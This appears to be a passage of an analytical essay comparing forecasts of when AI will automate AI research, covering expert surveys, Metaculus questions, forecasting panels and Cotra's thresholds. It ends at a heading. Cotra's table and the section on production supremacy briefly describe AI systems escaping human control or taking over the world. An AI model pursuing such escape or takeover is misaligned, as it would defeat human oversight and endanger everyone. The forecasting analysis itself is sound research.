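Two of the questions ask when machines will be able to outperform people at everything. One is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about full automation of labor, which exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions tell respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and both add "Think feasibility, not adoption".

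AI Impacts put the first question to some participants and the second to others. In the 2023 survey, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 and the second group's in 2116, 69 years later. The 2024 results in the table below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth wave, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

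| Wave | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents forecast that it would arrive later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two groups can't both be right.

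The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for every task reached 10% in 2027, and the forecast for every occupation reached it ten years later, in 2037. The choice of question therefore matters less for deciding how soon to start worrying than for estimating a median date.

The way Grace and colleagues combine the answers explains part of this. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then average the curves:

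*P*(*t*) = [*P*₁(*t*) + *P*₂(*t*) + … + *P*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Here *P*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the event by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The year 2116 is when this average reaches 50%, not the date that the middle respondent gave. If a third of a group thinks the event will practically never happen, the other two thirds must reach 75% on average before the group reaches 50%, which could be many decades after they reach 50% themselves. A minority of firm sceptics can therefore greatly delay the year in which the average reaches 50% while barely affecting the year in which it passes 10%.

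AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers by taking medians across respondents instead of means, fitting more flexible curves, and pooling the two questions into one forecast of automation. The resulting forecast is 2073. It also finds that the forecast for tasks has had far more publicity than the one for occupations, although earlier reports gave them equal prominence.

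Pooling the answers makes sense if the two questions describe the same event and their wording only biases respondents in opposite directions. If respondents took them to be about different events, the pooled date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either.

### What could account for 69 years?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they list several possible explanations. One is that only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who expected a major war, for example, would give later dates for occupations.

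Disruption can't be the main reason for the gap between the two forecasts unless researchers are extremely pessimistic. Under the original method of combining answers, the forecast for occupations reaches only 20% by 2051, when the forecast for tasks is already above 50%. If both groups had the same event in mind, disruption would have to prevent or delay it in at least three-fifths of the futures in which it would otherwise have happened by then.

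People may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". However, respondents to the same survey gave machines a 50% chance of being able to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040, so they evidently didn't expect robotics to delay automation until the next century. Wiring is only one physical job, though, and "every occupation" includes whichever job turns out to be hardest to automate.

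Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and instead forecast deployment, when machines actually replace workers. But 69 years would be a very long lag between the two, even longer than American factories took to adopt electricity.

The order of the questions may matter most. Before respondents estimated when full automation of labor would arrive, they estimated when four occupations would be automated and named a job they thought would be among the last. The group asked about every task did not answer these questions first. Naming such a job could easily move a respondent's estimate by decades. It could improve the forecast by reminding respondents of work they would have overlooked, or distort it by making them focus too much on one vivid example. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same questions about jobs before the question about tasks.

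Answers to a different question give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extrapolate those rates of progress and get a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. However, the projection covers one research area at a time, and human-level performance in each area separately may not be enough to do every job.

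### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also used two forms of the question. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each was reached. The other half received periods and gave the probability of arrival within each. For high-level machine intelligence, the periods were 10, 20 and 40 years.

Under the same definition, respondents asked for years forecast a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, while those asked for probabilities forecast it within 34 years, by 2057. The headline date of 2047 gives both forms of the question equal weight because Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

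This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The movement is still real, since both waves mixed the two forms of the question in the same way, and even the later of the two 2023 dates is sooner than the combined 2022 forecast. But a gap of this size could appear between people who agree about both AI and the definition if one answers a survey that asks for years and the other gives probabilities.

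### When machines could replace AI researchers

One of the four occupations was "AI researcher"; the others were truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. The question about AI researchers is the survey's most direct one about automating AI research, and respondents skipped it more often than any other. About one in ten of those who saw the version asking for a number of years left it blank.

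Grace and colleagues chart AI researchers with surgeons and the two general milestones, on an axis that reaches 2150, while truck drivers and salespeople appear among milestones for the next decade or so. Among respondents who gave years, the average wait for a 50% chance of automating AI researchers was about 22 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, after trimming extreme answers. The wait for every task fell by only about 12 years. Of the four occupations, only AI researcher has an earlier forecast date than in 2016.

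Respondents nonetheless tended to see work like their own as unusually hard to automate. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the sciences, with 77. Healthcare got 56 and management 49. Cotra, by contrast, expected AI research to be easier to automate than most sciences. The respondents know the work well, but people may also notice the difficulties of their own jobs more than those of other jobs.

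The date for AI researchers comes from the same series of questions that produced 2116, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2047 date for every task. Whatever made the 2116 date so late probably affected the date for AI researchers too. AI research consists of tasks, so a consistent forecaster can't date its automation later than that of every task. But if the survey's date for AI researchers fell after 2047, it wouldn't follow that researchers expect their own jobs to outlast everyone else's. The gap would mostly reflect the wording of the questions, so it wouldn't be a safe estimate of the delay between automating AI research and automating every task.

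A fairer comparison stays with questions about tasks. Several of these describe parts of AI research.

| What machines could do, without further human help | 50% date in the 2023 wave |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model so that it does better on a set benchmark | by 2028 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | about 2035 |
| Carry out a study on a given question and write a paper good enough for such a conference | about 2042 |
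| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The task in the third row is the closest to AI research as a whole, but it is easier because someone else supplies the research question and the machine needn't be cheaper than a person. Full automation of AI research should therefore come somewhat later than 2042, though no later than 2047, so counting it instead of high-level machine intelligence moves the median by at most about five years. This estimate is rough, since about 250 people dated each of the smaller tasks and the group varied by task. Still, five years is much less than the 69 years between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

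Respondents also don't seem to have expected AI research to be automated much earlier than other work. They may turn out to be wrong. Given the share of its research that Anthropic reports Claude already leads, it would be surprising if AI needed another 16 years to produce an acceptable conference paper.

### Would progress explode afterwards?

The survey asked some respondents to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

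The causal reason for counting automated AI research as transformative AI is roughly that it would greatly accelerate progress. A typical respondent gives only about a 50% chance that automating nearly all research would set off a tenfold acceleration within five years, so they shouldn't treat the two events as one. If they gave a 50% chance to that automation by some year, they should give only about a 25% chance to it both happening by then and setting off the acceleration.

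Two further questions asked what would follow high-level machine intelligence.

| | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological improvement worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These 2023 medians have hardly changed since 2016, even though the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved by 14 years. Respondents seem to expect such machines to do the same things as before, but at a different time.

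The questions have a drawback for anyone interested in AI research, because they cover only the period after machines can do every task. In Cotra's account, the acceleration comes earlier and helps produce those machines. Someone who fully accepts her account might give a low answer because they expect the fastest progress to be over before that period begins.

The answers also fit badly with the late date for occupations. If machines can do every task in 2047, and there is an 80% chance of explosive progress within the following 30 years, it is hard to see why there should still be an even chance in 2116 that some occupation can't be automated. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the mismatch is another sign that the 2116 date depends heavily on how the question was worded.

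Another question bears on whether AI research needs more researchers or more computers. Respondents estimated how much AI progress would have been lost if the past decade had seen only half as much of each of several inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and that less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. This supports doubts that adding many AI researchers would speed up progress manyfold, but the evidence is weak. The estimates for the different inputs were fairly close, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

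### The 2024 wave and the people it missed

In the latest wave, the forecast date for every task moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for every occupation moved 18 years earlier, to 2098. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

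The answers date from December 2024, 21 months before they were published. Nearly all the growth that Anthropic reports in research led by Claude came after the survey.

AI Impacts' researchers also think their sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who know the most about automated AI research. Those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Even in 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Company researchers see the newest systems before anyone else does, though they may have a financial interest in believing that progress is fast. Including more of them would probably make the forecasts earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

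Each wave also uses a new sample, unlike expert panels that forecast repeatedly, so the change from 2047 to 2042 doesn't show how many researchers changed their minds.

### Lower thresholds and direct questions

Other surveys have used less strict definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out up to a tenth of tasks, which could easily include AI research, and drops the requirement that machines be cheaper.

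Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 about several levels of transformation. The median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time. The respondents were attendees who agreed to take part, and those at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than the rest, so the dates depend heavily on which conferences are surveyed.

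These surveys provide little information about how researchers regard the automation of their own field. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities about it, and 20 (80%) named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The sample was small and hand-picked, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of opinion across the field. It also reflects how dangerous the interviewees consider automation, not when they expect it.

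Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online survey from October 2026 in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when they expected recursive self-improvement and AGI. About 26% said that recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21% expected it within two years. The figures for AGI were 22% and 24%, which give almost the same total. The sample is small, and the definition of recursive self-improvement is loose enough to explain much of the result. It describes a system that contributes to creating a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Depending on whether respondents focus on "contributes" or on the human role, they can count today's AI-assisted research as recursive self-improvement or say that it is still years away.

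## Forecasting questions and how they are settled

People who answer a survey can each read its definition differently, and usually nobody checks their answers later. Forecasting platforms try to fix both problems by publishing in advance the criteria for settling each question. Metaculus, one such platform, publishes its users' median forecast for each question and scores the users once the question is settled. It has separate questions on "weakly general AI", the "first general AI system" and transformative AI. Automating AI research would not by itself settle any of them.

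### Weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the first question, requires a single system to meet four criteria. A typical college-educated person could easily meet all four.

| Criterion | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots that judges can't tell from people | Probably |
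| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a word such as "it" refers to | Probably |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score, almost certainly; the limit on training data, unclear |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Not clearly demonstrated |

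On the Turing test, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for five minutes and mistook its text for a person's 77% of the time. Leading models also beat PhD-level experts on a set of hard science questions, so they should be able to do school mathematics. The limit on training data is harder to meet. Developers already train models on nearly as much high-quality text as the public internet contains, so they would struggle to show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. A more capable model may be less likely to meet this limit, because its developer has probably trained it on more text.

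The system must also be "unified", able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, an online betting market, one user bet against the event because of this requirement and the *Montezuma's Revenge* test. Neither requirement has much to do with AI research. A company could automate its research with a collection of specialised systems, as Karnofsky imagined for PASTA, without any single system qualifying, and a system that passed all four tests could still be a poor researcher.

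Either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. The resolution date is then the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the vote comes much later.

This backdating may explain why the lower quartile of the newest Metaculus forecast was a date in the past. In late October 2026 the median was 3 September 2027, but the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so users were collectively giving about a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. Some may not have updated their forecasts, but the belief makes sense under these rules.

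### The first general AI system

The second question also requires one unified system, but sets harder tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* keeps a copy of the page. The system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send images and audio as well as text, and the judges try to ask difficult questions;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
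- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

Current systems probably meet the knowledge and programming criteria. The five-minute study is weak evidence of whether they would pass a two-hour test with determined judges. The robot requirement fits least well with the others, because progress in language or programming can't satisfy it. An AI company could replace all its researchers with software and still not meet the full list of criteria, because it had no robot that could build a model car.

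In October 2026 the median for this question was November 2030. Another Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and its median was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the first "general" system. Medians of different questions can't strictly be added, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But the order could still be right, since software could outthink people in every field before it could assemble a toy.

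Automated AI research still affects the forecast indirectly. A user who expects it to produce much better AI, and then better robots, will give an earlier date than one who expects robotics to advance at its usual pace.

### Transformative AI under its own name

The third question, Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), had 169 forecasters by February 2026, compared with about 1,900 for the question about the first general AI system. If "transformative" has its usual meaning, automating AI research settles the question only if it brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. But a forecaster who dates transformative AI from when that change becomes inevitable could still answer with the year AI research is automated.

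In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was November 2039. The median that day for the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% was January 2052. The 30% figure is close to Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, so Metaculus users evidently don't treat transformative AI and explosive growth as the same event. Part of the 12-year gap may come from different people answering the two questions.

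Metaculus takes a similar approach in a question that starts from Cotra's definition. It notes that growth in world output rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to about 1% after it. The same tenfold rise today would mean growth of around 30%, and the question uses a threshold of 25%. Forecasters' median estimate was that growth would reach that threshold about three and a half years after AGI. Yet in another question, their median for average growth five years after AGI was only 7.4%. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, but only 35 people had answered the second question.

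The medians of the three main questions have moved in different directions since 2025.

| Question | Median in 2025 | In between | Newest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2026 | June 2028 (in June 2026) | September 2027 (in October 2026) |
| First general AI system | June 2033 | February 2033 (in June 2026) | November 2030 (in October 2026) |
| Transformative AI | June 2037 | November 2039 (in November 2025) | May 2040 (in February 2026) |

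The forecast for weakly general AI moved later while AI was improving quickly. In 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026, whereas an earlier forecast had given October 2025. A median can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI. If someone spreads their probability evenly over four years, their median is the end of the second year. Once the first year passes without the event, three years remain and the median moves to the middle of the third. Users may also have realised that nobody was prioritising the Atari test.

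The later fall is harder to dismiss, because between June and October 2026 Metaculus users moved their forecast for the first general AI system more than two years earlier, even though four more months had passed without one. The forecast for transformative AI had moved to a date almost three years later between mid-2025 and February 2026, when Longterm Wiki recorded it at May 2040. That question has so few forecasters that a handful of new or changed answers could account for much of the change. The change also came before the other two forecasts fell, so the table doesn't show that users now expect general AI sooner and its effects later.

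### When a panel decides whether AGI exists

A question can also resolve on what people think. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they expect this if it happens. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains, AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

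- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

To count as AGI, a system that automates AI research must also do well in law, accountancy and every other occupation of this kind. A company that kept its automated researchers for internal use would also fail the commercial availability requirement. But AGI could come before full automation of AI research, since the definition leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation.

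The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the expert's median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a similar probability and a median year of 2047.

The condition makes these dates earlier than ordinary medians, because it leaves out every future in which agreement never comes or comes after 2100. To remove it, multiply the conditional probability by 80%:

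*P*(agreement by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Linear interpolation between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057. This estimate treats the median answers as one person's, but it shows roughly how much the condition matters. If the chance of agreement before 2100 were only 40%, the conditional median could still be 2050, but the unconditional probability would not reach 50% this century.

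These dates are much later than Metaculus's November 2030, but the two forecasts are for different events. The panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation and does not require a robot, while a system could pass the Metaculus tests without being able to do all the work of any one job.

The panel's rule has one clear advantage over a fixed test, which is that panelists can look at what a system actually does. Someone who wrote a list of tests in 2020 had to guess which abilities would accompany general intelligence. Several of those tests are now easy for systems that few people would call AGI, and the remaining one may be unmet mainly because nobody has tried it. But panelists can also raise their standards as AI improves, and refuse to call a system AGI even if it would have astonished them a few years earlier. The institute limits this by having them compare systems with human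 performance in 2025.

The rule also depends on who is on the panel. The institute introduced the panel as a three-year project, so a question that runs until 2100 needs later panels, whose members may think differently. Most panelists could also agree that AGI has arrived only well after it did, especially if the evidence came from inside a company. A test can give an exact date, but it still leaves some room for opinion, because three people decide a disputed case on Metaculus.

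Forecasts about opinions are easy to misreport. After criticism from readers, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an earlier question that asked what *share* of panelists would choose a given description of AI progress. The expected share can differ from the probability that a majority will choose that description. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 40% of panelists will say AGI exists, while another sees a 40% chance that all of them will and a 60% chance that none will. Both expect a share of 40%, but the first gives a majority no chance and the second gives it a 40% chance. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking directly about a majority.

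### Six years of AI progress in two

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration directly. They asked eight forecasters with AI expertise and ten superforecasters for the probability that AI would progress at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. That would require at least three times the average rate of progress in those six years.

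The study measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines spending on computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Because the question concerns growth factors, tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had been growing tenfold each year, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year to achieve in two years the millionfold growth that used to take six.

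| | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Chance if AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" under the condition about month-long projects, but doesn't specify that this is the superforecasters' figure. A reader who applied it to the experts too would conclude that assuming this progress in AI research slightly lowered their estimates.

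The condition brought the two groups' forecasts much closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. The experts barely changed theirs, either because they already expected AI to do this well or because they didn't think success on month-long projects would tell them much about the pace of progress. Another of the study's conditions makes the second explanation more plausible, because the experts thought an acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could *replace* human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

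A superforecaster who held both of the group's median views could give AI at most a 44% chance of beating researchers on month-long projects, because 0.44 × 18% already accounts for the whole 8%.

The larger disagreement was about what would follow. The study asked about extreme events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. METR reports that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, and AGI to mean enormous changes in energy use. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such changes.

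Evidence from research projects might therefore settle much of the argument about whether automation would speed up AI progress, but people could agree on that and still disagree strongly about whether the speed-up would change the world. The causal reason for counting automated AI research as transformative AI requires both that it speeds up AI progress and that the speed-up changes the world. There were 18 participants, who METR says are not a representative sample, so the figures are better evidence of where people disagree than of how likely an acceleration is.

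Even this question would be hard to settle, because it relies on a hypothetical panel to compare two models' economic value and decide whether they perform equally well. A surge in spending on chips could also cause the acceleration without any help from automated research, although both groups thought this unlikely.

### Could anyone write a question about automated AI research?

Forecasters often ask about things that are easier to observe than the automation of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions from late 2025 about AI possibly speeding up its own development. They covered the best score on a programming benchmark, the share of junior staff among technology companies' new hires, and AI companies' value per employee. Each question has a clear answer, but none of the answers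 would show that AI research had been automated. A weak economy could keep hiring low, and an investment bubble could drive up a company's value.

A precise target can also go out of date quickly. The median expert expected the best score on the benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model reached it soon after the survey closed. That model solved five of the 15 problems it faced, so its apparently large advance over the 14% expected for 2026 rested on about three problems.

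A direct question might look like this. It would resolve on the first date by which an AI company had met all four conditions:

1. The company has released one of the world's ten most capable AI models in the past year, according to a named public index.
2. For six months in a row, no person has proposed, coded, run or interpreted any of its AI research. People may still set budgets and approve releases.
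3. During those months, AI progress at the company was at least 90% as fast as it would have been with its human researchers.
4. The company has published its records, and an independent auditor has confirmed them.

The first condition excludes small projects that automate trivial research. The second allows a cautious company to keep human approval, which the stricter Apollo standard does not. The third excludes a laboratory that runs without people but achieves very little. Together they come close to what full automation means, and the question might never resolve.

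AI companies hold nearly all the evidence on how far AI research has been automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that information on this automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Early transparency laws don't focus on it. Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would do so far less reliably. They also explain that a company might withhold its figures because they could help competitors or attract regulators. Their suggested warning sign, AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research, also depends on data that companies may withhold. Anthropic's published share of research led by Claude is useful, but a forecasting question that relied on such a figure would let the company choose what to measure and when to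 publish it.

Some AI research happens in public. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, and METR has classified the contributions by humans and AI agents. A forecasting question about these records could be settled without any company's cooperation, but it would cover only a narrow kind of research, with a fixed goal and a quick way to check success. Choosing a research programme and deciding which expensive experiments to run are much harder to observe.

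The third condition is worse, because it concerns something that didn't happen. An auditor would need to know how fast the company would have progressed with its researchers. Estimates of the usual pace are too rough for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which algorithms became about three times more efficient each year, but which can't rule out anything from two to six times. Since these improvements multiply, the right comparison is between logarithms:

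ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 and ln 6 / ln 3 = 1.63.

The true pace of algorithmic progress could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 163% of the central estimate. That range is too wide to tell whether a company without researchers was progressing at 90% of its former speed. The company's private data might be better, but its progress would also vary from one half-year to the next because of new chips, lucky ideas or a failed training run.

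Finally, perhaps no company would try to do its research without people. Even if AI systems could do all the research, a company would keep its best people for as long as they added anything or it wanted someone to watch the systems. Cotra's later thought experiment of removing all the human staff avoids this difficulty only because nobody has to carry it out. A real forecasting question cannot be settled until a company does carry it out, which would be expensive and possibly reckless.

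How a question is settled can greatly change the forecast. Someone might give a 60% chance that AI will be able to run a leading company's research by 2032, but only a 25% chance that, if so, a company will remove people from that research for six months and publish the proof in time. They should then give a question that requires all of this a 15% chance of resolving yes by 2032. A reader who saw only the 15% might think they were sceptical about AI.

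A controlled trial could reduce the problem without risking the whole laboratory. A company could randomly choose some research teams, leave their work to AI systems for three months, and compare the results with those of teams that kept their people. But if people had already chosen the projects, the AI systems wouldn't be doing all of the research. A fair trial would have to let the AI systems choose the projects too, and run long enough for bad choices to show.

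## Cotra and Greenblatt give odds for several thresholds

Cotra, who now works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research have each recently forecast several thresholds at the same time. Any difference between one person's forecasts therefore comes from the thresholds, because the beliefs behind them are the same. Neither the AI Impacts surveys nor Cotra's 2022 revision allowed such a clean comparison.

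### Four events by the end of 2026

Cotra published her odds in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

| Event | What counts | Chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research | If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% | 10% |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | An AI system achieves ambitious long-term goals in any field better than that field's leading expert, in similar time and at similar cost | 5% |
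| Self-sufficient AI | If all humans died, AI systems could maintain the machinery they run on and keep increasing their own numbers indefinitely | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and even a highly coordinated effort by the US military could not destroy or recapture them | 0.5% |

Cotra thought nothing very dramatic was likely to happen during the year. She gave a 10% chance of automated AI research and a 2.5% chance of AI that no longer needs people, so her odds of transformative AI depend on which threshold defines it.

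AI that beats the best expert in every field can do AI research, so Cotra's 5% for top-expert-dominating AI falls almost entirely within her 10% for automated AI research. These odds imply about an even chance that, if AI took over AI research during 2026, top-expert-dominating AI would also arrive by the end of the year. In her main scenario, AI research is automated around the middle of the year and a rapid intelligence explosion follows. The resulting systems might then work out how to run their own supply chain with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots in production, or with other machines.

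That pace is extraordinary, but it applies only to futures in which AI research is automated within the year. Progress would have to be unusually fast for that to happen, so the later steps would probably be fast too. In those futures, the choice between automated research and self-sufficient AI changes the date by a few months, but it changes the probability fourfold because the deadline is so close.

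### What the 25% test allows

The test measures how much people still contribute to progress rather than how many tasks they do. If AI agents did 90% of the work but always got stuck without someone to do the rest, firing the staff would stop progress. Figures such as the share of research that Claude leads therefore can't show how close a company is to passing. In January, Cotra thought progress at the leading company would basically stop without its people.

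A company that passes may still have useful researchers. If progress without them runs at 75% of its former pace, their work had been making it a third faster. Cotra expected the researchers to set broad goals, such as finding training algorithms that need fewer examples, while thousands of agents ran dozens of experiments on their own. Greenblatt sets a stricter threshold for full automation, at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%.

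Cotra calls the 25% figure arbitrary. Unlike her 2022 definition, the test does not require AI progress to speed up, so AI that replaced the staff would pass even if progress slowed slightly. Someone who counts automated AI research as transformative because it accelerates progress would need to add that requirement.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra described three thresholds that apply to any field of work:

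- **Adequacy:** machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow the field more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** the field would do better without people.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Taking away the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to much more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. A field of work can therefore rely heavily on machines without being close to automated.

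Chess has reached supremacy. A person working with a chess program can hold their own against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but then they add cost without improving the play. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible on a given budget would use the program alone.

AI research could pass the threshold of adequacy without anyone noticing. The only sure test is to remove the people, and no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely keep it going. Cotra thought agents working alone would probably get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. But she wasn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might advance the field a little over several years.

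Parity can be a very different threshold from the 25% test, even though the two sound similar. Suppose AI makes a company's research *s* times as fast as its people could manage alone. Losing the AI would then slow research by a fraction 1 − 1/*s*. Parity arrives when losing the people would slow it by less than that, which means AI alone would be faster than people alone.

| Speed-up from AI (*s*) | Loss without AI | Pace AI alone must exceed for parity | Pace AI alone must exceed for the 25% test |
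|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 17% | 83% of the combined pace | 75% |
| 2 times | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times | 90% | 10% | 75% |

If AI makes research ten times faster, a company could reach parity even though firing its people would slow it by almost 90%. Cotra says parity and the 25% test will probably be met at similar times. This is reasonable if AI goes quickly from a very useful assistant to a near-complete replacement, but neither definition guarantees it.

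### Six milestones and the two-to-three-times claim

Cotra applied the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two fields she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories, the machines inside those factories, and power plants.

She gave a median date for each of the six milestones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) quotes her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. The other entries below follow from the gaps she describes and the order in which the milestones must come.

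| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | by about 2028 | no later than mid-2032 |
| Parity | early 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | within about a year of research parity | mid-2032 or later |

She expects supremacy to follow soon after research parity because parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. The resulting AI should need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, run mines and make semiconductors. Automating production would then mainly require building enough machines and deploying AI to run them. At supremacy in AI production, she thinks, human involvement would hinder almost any goal in the physical world, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

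Cotra claims that when someone expects transformative AI in only a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait. Her own forecasts fit this claim, with a wait from early 2026 of about two years for research adequacy, four for research parity and a little over six for production parity.

The claim concerns the length of the wait. A two-year difference between definitions turns a wait of two years into four, but a wait of 20 years into only 22. That difference would hardly have mattered in 2020, when Cotra's median was 30 years away, but it matters a great deal to someone who expects automated AI research in 2028 and has to decide what to do before then.

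### Cotra's revisions during 2026

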